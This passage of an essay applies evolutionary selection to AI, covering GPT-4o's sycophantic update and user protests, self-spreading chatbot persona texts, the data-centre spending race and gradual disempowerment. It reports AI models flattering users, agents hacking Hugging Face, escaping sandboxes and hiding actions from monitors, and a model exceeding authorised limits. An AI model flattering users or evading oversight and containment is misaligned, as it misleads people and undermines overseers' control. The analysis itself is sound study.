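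5. Could people stop it? A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but not the copies that people have downloaded. Those copies will spread only while somebody wants them, unless they learn to spread themselves. A developer that would rather stop, but expects its rivals to carry on, is in much the same position as Butler's mill owner who hated steam engines.

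## Chatbot personalities that users keep in use

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular AI model that had been part of ChatGPT since May 2024, and users protested until the company brought it back. Many of the protesters had grown fond of its personality, the manner and apparent character it kept from one chat to the next. People also grow fond of steam engines, but a chatbot can generate requests to be kept in use. This makes GPT-4o the closest example so far of a technology that changes people in ways that lead them to preserve it.

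### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering. The company says the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

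Two small increases in the weight given to approval can together make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even if neither would alone. Suppose the honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while the flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has weight $1-w$, the honest answer scores $8-3w$ and the flattering one $6+3w$, so the flattering one wins once $w$ is above 1/3. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, but raising it again to 0.4 puts the flattering one ahead.

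The new version of GPT‑4o did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

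This is a real case of blind selection inside a process that people controlled. OpenAI's guidelines discourage flattery, and nobody there seems to have wanted it, yet approval ratings favoured it. Müller and colleagues warned about this kind of selection, but the quick reversal supports Boudry's view that developers act like breeders. OpenAI could undo the change quickly because it ran every copy of the model and still had the earlier version. The flattery was also extreme enough for people to notice, and a milder form might have lasted much longer.

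Flattery counts as a selfish trait only if it left users worse off, and OpenAI published no measurements of that. The best evidence comes from two experiments with 1,604 people in Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Some of them may have been right, so the experiments don't directly measure harm, but they do show that people can prefer a chatbot whose advice makes their conflicts harder to resolve.

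### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let paying customers keep it. Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade* reports that he also said the company would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models. This gave people who wanted to preserve GPT-4o a reason to keep using it.

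Not all the protesters were in love with a chatbot. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that many complained about GPT-5's performance and about losing the choice of model, and that GPT-5's supporters tended to dismiss them as lonely.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company didn't say whether that was a share of all users or only of those who could choose GPT-4o, which had returned only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, though it continued to offer it to software developers.

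Some of what people liked about GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT after the model was removed. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have settings for warmth and a "Friendly" tone. Designers copied GPT-4o's warmth into these models, much as Cadillac's rivals copied the electric starter.

The protests show that users' attachment can keep a model in use after its maker has decided to drop it. But ordinary consumer choice may also explain this, because a company that restores a product for paying customers is giving them what they want.

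### Measuring attachment

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of the August protest, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and classified all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6.3% did both, so about a third did at least one. Posts that described the switch as forced were more likely to discuss users' rights.

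The posts came from only 381 accounts, and most people with no strong feelings about GPT-4o would not have used the hashtag. The study is therefore evidence of why people protested, but not of how many users were attached. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate their grief or anger for a public audience.

A larger project analysed 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, covering December 2022 to November 2025. According to *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out. At least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement, which the researchers contrast with OpenAI's estimate of 1.9%. OpenAI's figure covers how people use ChatGPT rather than what they complain about, so both figures could be right if a small group of attached users made a large share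 of the complaints.

The best data on ordinary use come from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT. They used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and ran a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and very heavy users were more likely to report feeling dependent. The trial randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot but let them choose how much to use it, so heavy use may cause dependence, or people who are already lonely may use it more.

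### Lopez's report

The strongest claim that chatbot personalities behave like parasites comes from Adele Lopez, who published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. She looked by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. In the comments, she says she recorded 115 cases and guesses that the true number is between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

In a typical case, someone came to believe that their chatbot had "awakened" and began posting on its behalf, often using text the chatbot had mostly written. The posts had similar themes, especially spirals, consciousness and recursion (roughly, a process that feeds back into itself). Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o. The increase came before the flattering update, so she suspects an earlier update on 27 March.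 She thinks a feature OpenAI released on 10 April, which let ChatGPT draw on past chats, may also have contributed.

People also copied these personalities. They posted short texts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chat, and longer records meant to let a particular character continue in a new chat or in another company's model. Lopez tried a few of the short texts, and about half worked, even with GPT-5. Unlike Blackmore's tremes, the texts usually needed a person to paste them.

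Some of the people Lopez describes lost touch with reality, although she says this was the exception and that a few people may have been helped. She still thinks most of the relationships harmed the user, because the chatbot reinforced false beliefs and an inflated sense of importance. One commenter asked what data supported this, and Lopez accepted that readers might not think she had shown the harm. Another suggested that the users were acting out of misguided altruism, trying to help what they took to be a conscious being. Lopez replied that a user's good intentions don't rule out parasitism. She is right that selection doesn't depend on intentions, since barnyard grass survives when weeders mistake it for rice, whether or not they mean any harm. But parasitism also requires harm, and her evidence for that is weak.

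Lopez's search method also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from her cases. She searched public posts, which misses people who keep their chats private and finds too many personalities that encourage posting, the trait in question. She had few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the model introduced an idea. She also had no comparison group. She suspects that mental illness and heavy drug use made people more susceptible, but either could cause distress without a chatbot.

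### Three ways to explain the pattern

Selection may favour chatbot personalities that get people to copy them. Raymond Douglas develops this idea in *Persona Parasitology*, but he argues that the replicator is the pattern of information and that the personality is more like a symptom. A personality can therefore be, or at least seem, sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads in a way that harms the user. Douglas expects personalities that get people to post a lot to be more harmful than those that depend on a long private relationship, just as parasites can be more harmful when they move easily between hosts.

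Douglas also predicts that if selection is strong, distinct variants should have emerged by late 2026, each suited to a different audience or way of spreading. If the personalities still look much the same, that would be evidence against strong selection. He notes that the test would be less informative if the phenomenon stayed small, because variants would have had too few generations to diverge. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

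Another explanation is that one model had the same habits in millions of separate chats. Ten thousand cases among 500 million weekly users is one in 50,000, and even a tendency that rare would be enough to produce all of Lopez's cases without anyone copying anything. She reports that some users were upset to find their ideas in other people's posts and thought somebody had stolen them, which suggests that the ideas arose independently. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that messages they had bred to spread between AI agents tended to converge on consciousness and similar themes, whatever their subject. A brief warning made agents almost immune to the messages.

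The timing also fits this explanation. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argues that GPT-4o learned to produce vaguely spiritual text because some users rewarded it, and says that new cases largely stopped appearing after the model was withdrawn. A Reddit moderator in the same discussion estimates that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another commenter, apparently Lopez, checked her original cases in December 2025 and found only about half still active. These are impressions rather than careful counts, and people may also have lost interest or moved to private groups.

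Communities may also spread these texts because their members value them. Users of Soulmate, a companion app, faced a similar loss when it shut down. Lai cites a study by Banks in which some of them tried to recreate their companion on another service. They did this because they missed a companion that mattered to them, which explains their behavior without a parasite. Campaigners for AI rights also spread texts on purpose, though for a different reason.

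These explanations can all be partly true. Suppose a model's habits start $s$ cases, and each case leads to an average of $R$ others through copied texts. If $R$ is less than 1, the total is

$$s(1+R+R^2+\cdots)=\frac{s}{1-R}$$

With 1,000 spontaneous cases, the total is 1,250 if $R$ is 0.2 and 5,000 if $R$ is 0.8. The fraction of cases due to copying is $R$. If the company withdraws the model and no other model starts new cases, the pattern dies out if $R$ is below 1 and keeps growing if $R$ is above 1. The apparent decline after GPT-4o suggests that $R$ is below 1 on the models that replaced it.

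A personality can also return through training data. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made the news for its strange and emotional conversations. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but journalists and bloggers had already published many of the conversations. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, explain that these texts entered the training data of later models, which can now imitate the character. They collected 4,536 stories from 12 models, some playing Sydney and some not. In one story, a recent model playing Sydney repeated nearly identical phrases, as the original had.

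Sydney is an active replicator because its features affected how often people copied its words. An ordinary search assistant wouldn't have made the news. But a model imitates Sydney mainly when somebody asks it to, and nothing suggests that the people who ask are worse off for it.

### A study that could separate them

Researchers would need to follow particular texts from person to person and compare what happened with what each explanation predicts:

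| | Selection among texts | One model's habits | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had users seen a similar text before their own case began? | Usually | Often not | Usually, through people they know |
| Does a text reproduce its own variant? | Yes | No, the model's usual themes appear whichever text people use | Perhaps, but spread doesn't depend on it |
| What best predicts spread? | Features of the text | The model people use | Who shares it, and where |
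| How do people who spread it fare? | Possibly worse, without slowing the spread | No particular pattern | Mostly well, by their own account |

Researchers would first trace texts across users. Public posts have dates, and unusual phrases or shared mistakes can show that one text descends from another. But two users of the same model may get the same phrase independently, so researchers would also need private chat logs, which users could donate, to see whether someone pasted in a text before the personality appeared.

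They could then measure fidelity by trying each text in fresh chats on several models, without real users. Judges who didn't know which text had been used in which chat would rate how closely the personality in each chat resembled the original. Some chats should start without any such text. If the same character appeared just as often in those chats, the text would not be the cause of the resemblance.

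To compare how well variants spread, the researchers should look at texts that appeared in the same forum at about the same time, since a popular forum could make any text look contagious. They should also count each variant separately, because selection can operate while the whole population shrinks. Suppose two variants start with 1,000 users each, and in every round each user is replaced by an average of 0.9 new users for one variant and 0.5 for the other. After five rounds, the first has about 590 users and the second about 31. The phenomenon would seem to be fading, but the more contagious variant's share of users would have risen from 50% to 95%.

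Researchers still need to find out whether the variants that spread best are worse for the people who spread them. They could ask these people about their sleep, work, friendships and mental health, and compare the answers with those of similar people who used the same models but didn't spread the texts. They would need information from before each case began, since people in distress may be more likely both to become attached to a chatbot personality and to post about it. It would be wrong to give anyone a text that might harm them to see what happens, and researchers who found a participant in crisis would have to offer help.

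OpenAI's removals provide a safer test, because the company withdrew GPT-4o for its own reasons. Researchers could compare heavy users of GPT-4o with similar people who mostly used other models, before and after February 2026. They would have to follow both groups for months, because grief just after the removal would show how attached people were, but not whether the model had been good for them. Smokers, for example, often feel terrible in the week after they quit, even though quitting is good for them.

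### Five questions for chatbot personalities

1. What do people copy? OpenAI copied GPT-4o's weights onto its servers, designers copied some of its warmth into later models, and users copied texts that bring out a particular character. A personality can survive by one of these routes after another has closed.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in trials with users, and every copy had the same fault. For the texts that users share, nobody has measured either spread or inheritance properly.
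3. Who selects, and for what? Developers select for ratings, use and safety, while users select by carrying on with some chats and abandoning others. In April 2025, selection for flattery was blind until people noticed the result.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? Some became attached to GPT-4o and campaigned for it, which kept it in ChatGPT for six more months. The change affected a particular model and not just AI in general, so it is better evidence than the phones and chargers that help all digital information to spread. But the campaigners may have been protecting something that was good for them.
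5. Could people stop it? OpenAI undid the flattering update within days and eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite the protests. A person who depends on a chatbot for comfort may find it much harder to stop. Lopez also expects some of these personalities to continue on models that people have already downloaded.

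## Data centres and whether AI developers can stop

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had newer models to offer instead. Giving up work on new models would be much harder, because companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment for AI, and AI models do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. In 2026, some of the people in charge of this industry did stop for a few weeks at a time, which they should have been unable to do if Butler's joke has come true anywhere.

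### What the companies are building

Four companies do much of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their plans for capital spending, which means spending on long-lived things such as buildings and machines:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
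| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The October total is roughly 0.6% of the world's annual economic output. Some of it pays for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. But most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and data-centre sites, according to Financial Times figures relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the three months to late July.

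The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. Its figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, films and bank payments.

Dollar totals are only a rough measure of human effort. They exaggerate the labour involved because a large part of the price of an AI chip is the designer's profit. Butler would have wanted to know how many people now spend their working lives on AI equipment, but nobody seems to have counted them.

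### Does expected profit explain it?

The companies do have customers. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48%. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because other firms delivered computing capacity late. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

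Spending has grown much faster than the cash to pay for it, though. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies invested $257 billion and took in $402 billion from their operations. A year later they invested $497 billion and took in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and to have a combined cash flow of about minus $163 billion.

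Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on the day after its October results. Investors were worried about slower growth in Google's search business as well as spending on data centres. Heavy spending ahead of revenue is normal for anything that takes years to build, as it was for railways.

Fear of rivals probably explains much of the rest. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that underinvesting was a dramatically greater risk for the company than overinvesting. That can be a sensible view for each company even if it leaves all of them poorer. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion, and a data centre costs $30 billion:

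- If neither builds, each makes $50 billion.
- If only one builds, it takes $90 billion of the market and makes $60 billion after costs, while its rival makes $10 billion.
- If both build, they split the market again and make $20 billion each.

Building data centres pays better for each company whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither built. Expected profit explains each company's decision, but shareholders as a whole may not gain. Customers may gain a great deal, because they get better services while the companies bear the cost.

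Butler's mill owner was in the same position, and explaining it requires no selfish trait in a chip or a model. To show that AI itself plays a part, researchers would have to find companies that build more than profit and rivalry can justify because of some feature of AI. They could start by studying the advice AI models give. If firms that consult AI models about their investment plans buy more AI equipment than similar firms that don't, and if models that recommend it more strongly become more common as a result, the replicator account would help explain the extra building.

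### How AI could change its builders without any aims

Competition can frighten a cautious AI developer into speeding up, or make it less important if it stays cautious.

Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one each own half of an industry's computers. The cautious company adds 40% to its stock each year and the reckless one adds 90%. After three years the cautious company has almost tripled in size, but it owns only 29% of the computers. The rest belong to a company that doesn't slow down, even though neither company has changed its policy. This shift falls under the selection term of the Price equation, while a company abandoning its caution to keep up would fall under the transmission term.

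The same thing could happen between countries, if those that build faster gain wealth or military power at the expense of those that hold back. It could also happen inside a company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees share such worries and half of them resign. The worried share of the workforce falls from 10% to about 5%, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind. (A resignation can also make colleagues more worried, so the overall effect could go either way.)

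This process could fill the industry with people who build AI quickly, even if most people would have preferred a slower pace. It resembles the way farming groups outgrew foragers, and it doesn't require AI to want anything. But what spreads is a way of running a company or a country. AI helps the fast builders win, as better ploughs or cheaper steel might.

Cautious developers don't always lose to less cautious ones. Anthropic presents itself as a company that puts safety first, and it has grown very fast. Customers may pay more for a model they trust, and regulators can punish companies that cause accidents. To find out whether caution helps developers more than it holds them back, researchers could score them on specific practices, such as how long they test a model before releasing it, and then check whether low-scoring developers gained computers, staff and customers. There are so few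 leading developers that one company's luck could easily distort the result.

### How much of AI development still runs through people

People always took part in copying steam engines, parking rules and wheat. AI models now do some of the work of making new AI models, and the most detailed public figures on this come from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores quality.

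Writing code is only one stage of development. If it takes 30% of the total time and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole process runs only about 1.4 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic faces this limit because people can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it. That helps explain why Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress even though Claude wrote most of the code.

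In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates its research and development tasks on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the levels that matter most:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | At least large pieces of the work, under close human direction | over 90% |
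| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from start to finish, given a general instruction and a human supervisor | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with nobody involved | none |

The figure for AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% six months later. That rise is striking, but "leads" is a misleading word here, because in ordinary English the person who gives the instruction and supervises the work leads it.

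These figures are also Anthropic's own. It built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February, and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's employee survey was too small and too coarsely worded to show much. It also objected that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating the whole process.

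Deciding what to do seems to be the hardest part to automate. In one of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

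Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had been going in the wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done next. A model from November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and one from April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than people, because the company picked only moments when the researcher was going wrong.

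In Blackmore's terms, machines now produce much of the variation at Anthropic, while people still do most of the selecting. People also make the chips, build the data centres and run the power stations. A model that could design its successor without help would still need thousands of workers and someone to pay them.

### Gradual disempowerment

What would happen if AI did most of the world's work as well as most of its coding? Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power or improving suddenly. (Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Persona Parasitology*, was a member of the team.)

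Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't ruin all of them without weakening itself. If AI models do these people's work, the government can ignore its citizens and remain strong. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to please taxpayers.

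Losses in one area then make losses in others worse. Companies that need few workers get richer and lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws make them richer still. An institution that keeps slower, more expensive people in charge falls behind those that don't. In the end, people might be unable to influence what happens or even to feed themselves, though nobody planned it.

This argument extends the mechanism of selection among builders to every institution that could use AI. Any selfish trait in it belongs to the companies and states, which could grow by abandoning the people they once served, and the AI itself doesn't need to be selfish.

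*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own things. If AI took every job, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the human owners of the companies and computers. Governments could tax the income from AI heavily and give the money to everyone else. On this view, the likelier danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. It rates everyone losing control, even though AI does what its owners intend, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its owners intend.

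The objection works well against the claim that everybody would lose, but it is much less reassuring for people who don't own a data centre. After their labour had lost its value, they would have to rely on their votes for protection, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes alone would be enough.

Another question in the notes is why the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would let competition ruin them, when they are few enough to make a deal and could ask truthful AI models for advice. The best attempt in the notes to defend the paper suggests an answer. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models, people with doubts might use AI less and start fewer AI companies. Their share of the world's wealth would then shrink, and the leaders who had to make the deal would increasingly be people who saw no need for one.

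Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance it would provoke. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and striking Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of control.

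He is right that people resist, and a forecast that leaves this out is incomplete. But his own example, machine-breaking, isn't very encouraging, since he admits that its direct effect was often short-lived. Resistance in one country can also move data centre construction to another, so it can stop a race only if enough of the competing developers face it at the same time.

### The pauses of 2026

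In August, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

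In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then paused training of its most capable models and sent teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

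Outsiders couldn't fully check the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

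The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the idea that developers have already lost control of their work. OpenAI stopped when it decided to and, as far as outsiders can tell, restarted because it thought it had fixed the problem. But the pauses were too short to test whether a company can hold back under competition. Anthropic says that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working would increase the length of task its models could handle by about 6% during an 11-day pause and almost triple it during a six-month pause.

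Caution also takes computing power every day. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A company with a fixed number of chips that monitored all its models this way would have about 17% less computing power left for the models themselves. A large company can absorb that loss, particularly if the alternative is another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but it gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't monitor its models.

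### The refusals

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest evidence of competition changing a developer's policy, because the new rule mentions competitors. It also illustrates the transmission term of the Price equation, which covers change within developers rather than selection among them. Anthropic changed its own rule and kept growing, rather than being displaced by a reckless company.

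Anthropic's explanation is reasonable but limited. The Next Web reports that the company believes a pause by one developer would only change who was in the lead, and that it has called for a system that would let developers in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Altman also urged a slower pace, but as Ghaffary reports, he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could manage it safely on their own. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. So the few people whose agreement mattered most did not reach the kind of deal that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts would be easy.

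Governments can also slow AI without asking developers to restrain themselves. A halt on grid approvals for data centres, like the one in Texas, affects every company that needs a connection there, so none gains on its local rivals by ignoring it, though companies can still build in another state.

By the end of October, the main effect of all this on spending plans was hard to see. Fitzgerald's total had fallen slightly since July, but the reduction came from Microsoft's late deliveries. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

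### What would count as a test

If an AI company paused development for a long time while a rival kept going, that would be strong evidence against the claim that people can't stop. The evidence would be even stronger if the company lost customers and still didn't resume.

A pause that collapsed would be much harder to interpret. If OpenAI stopped for six months, watched a competitor overtake it and started again, believers in machine supremacy would say that AI controlled its builders. But competition would have the same effect in any industry where one firm alone tried to stop making a profitable product, so the collapse would fit both explanations equally well.

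Removing the rivalry between developers would help show whether competition or AI itself keeps them from stopping. If every leading developer joined an agreement to slow down, and each could verify that the others were keeping to it, fear of falling behind would no longer be a reason to continue. If the agreement held, that would suggest that competition had been the obstacle. If developers kept building anyway, researchers would still have to rule out profit, secret cheating and enthusiasm for the work before concluding that AI was the cause.

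### Five questions for AI data centres

1. What do people copy? They copy chip designs by the million, and companies imitate one another's data centres and investment plans. A data centre itself is an interactor, like an engine in a mill.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? Chips that do more work for each unit of electricity tend to sell better, and later generations keep the improvement, which is what buyers want. Nobody has shown that reckless developers spread faster than cautious ones.
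3. Who selects, and for what? Executives choose what to build, mostly for profit and to keep up with rivals. Investors and lenders can refuse to pay, and in October some of them sold their shares.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? Jedlička suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI could join its owners in a political bloc that defends it. Lenders have an interest too, since LaC News24 reports that five big technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. This would protect the industry as a whole without favouring one kind of AI over another.
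5. Could people stop it? They can halt a training run or cancel a release, and in 2026 they did both. Nobody has yet tried to stop the whole industry. An order for chips is much easier to cancel than a food supply, though the longer businesses rely on AI, the more it would cost them to go without it.

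## Humans and AI as a single evolving unit

Some evolutionary biologists have suggested that people and AI could become parts of one organism. Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology has developed the idea in three papers since 2023, one of them with Michael Hochberg. Butler also saw people and their machines as joined, with tools serving as limbs, but Rainey adds the requirement that the person and the AI reproduce together.

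### How a bacterium became part of the cell

In a major evolutionary transition, things that once reproduced separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. The closest precedent for people and AI is the complex cell found in all animals, plants and fungi, because it formed from two unrelated organisms.

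The two founders were a bacterium and an archaeon, a member of a separate branch of single-celled life. About two billion years ago, the bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, either by being swallowed or by invading it. Rainey and Hochberg think the relationship was probably loose at first and possibly hostile, according to passages from their paper that C C (2025) posted on a science forum.

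Living inside the host tied the two lineages together. When the host divided, each daughter cell received some of the bacteria, so bacteria that killed their host or stopped it dividing left fewer descendants. Many of the bacteria's genes moved into the host's DNA, and the host took over making most of the proteins the bacteria needed. After that, the bacteria couldn't leave, and the host largely controlled how often they divided. Their descendants are mitochondria, the energy suppliers that Blackmore compared people to.

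Both partners lost their independence, but the bacterium lost more. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. The host kept control of nearly all the genes, but almost none of its descendants can live without mitochondria or some remnant of them.

The two sides can still conflict. A mitochondrion that copies itself faster than the others in its cell can spread even if it produces less energy. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, which stops the mother's and father's mitochondria from competing inside their offspring.

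### A law about phones

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that two partners can evolve as a unit before they are able to reproduce together, because something outside them can reproduce them as a pair at first. He calls this scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. The researchers put equal numbers of each strain into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each.

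The green strain grew faster, and when the researchers chose at random which communities survived, it had taken over every one after 35 rounds. Both strains lasted when the researchers instead kept the communities closest to yellow, the color of an even mixture. Selection on whole communities had outweighed the faster strain's advantage within them.

Rainey's scaffold for people and AI is a law that would require everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. Human genes already pass from parent to child, so this copying would make the AI follow the same line of descent. He suggests that copying from only one parent might work best, as with mitochondria. He then expects people and their AI to become so dependent on each other that they no longer need the law.

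The experiment is good evidence that outside selection can hold a partnership together, but the proposed law would do much less than the researchers did. It would only enforce copying, whereas they also removed half the communities in every round, using a standard they had chosen. The claim that the partnership could then last without a scaffold rests mainly on mathematical models.

Rainey distinguishes AI from hammers, which people also depend on and pass down, because AI learns from its user and responds at once. This learning would make AI vary from family to family much more than hammers do.

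### One AI for everybody

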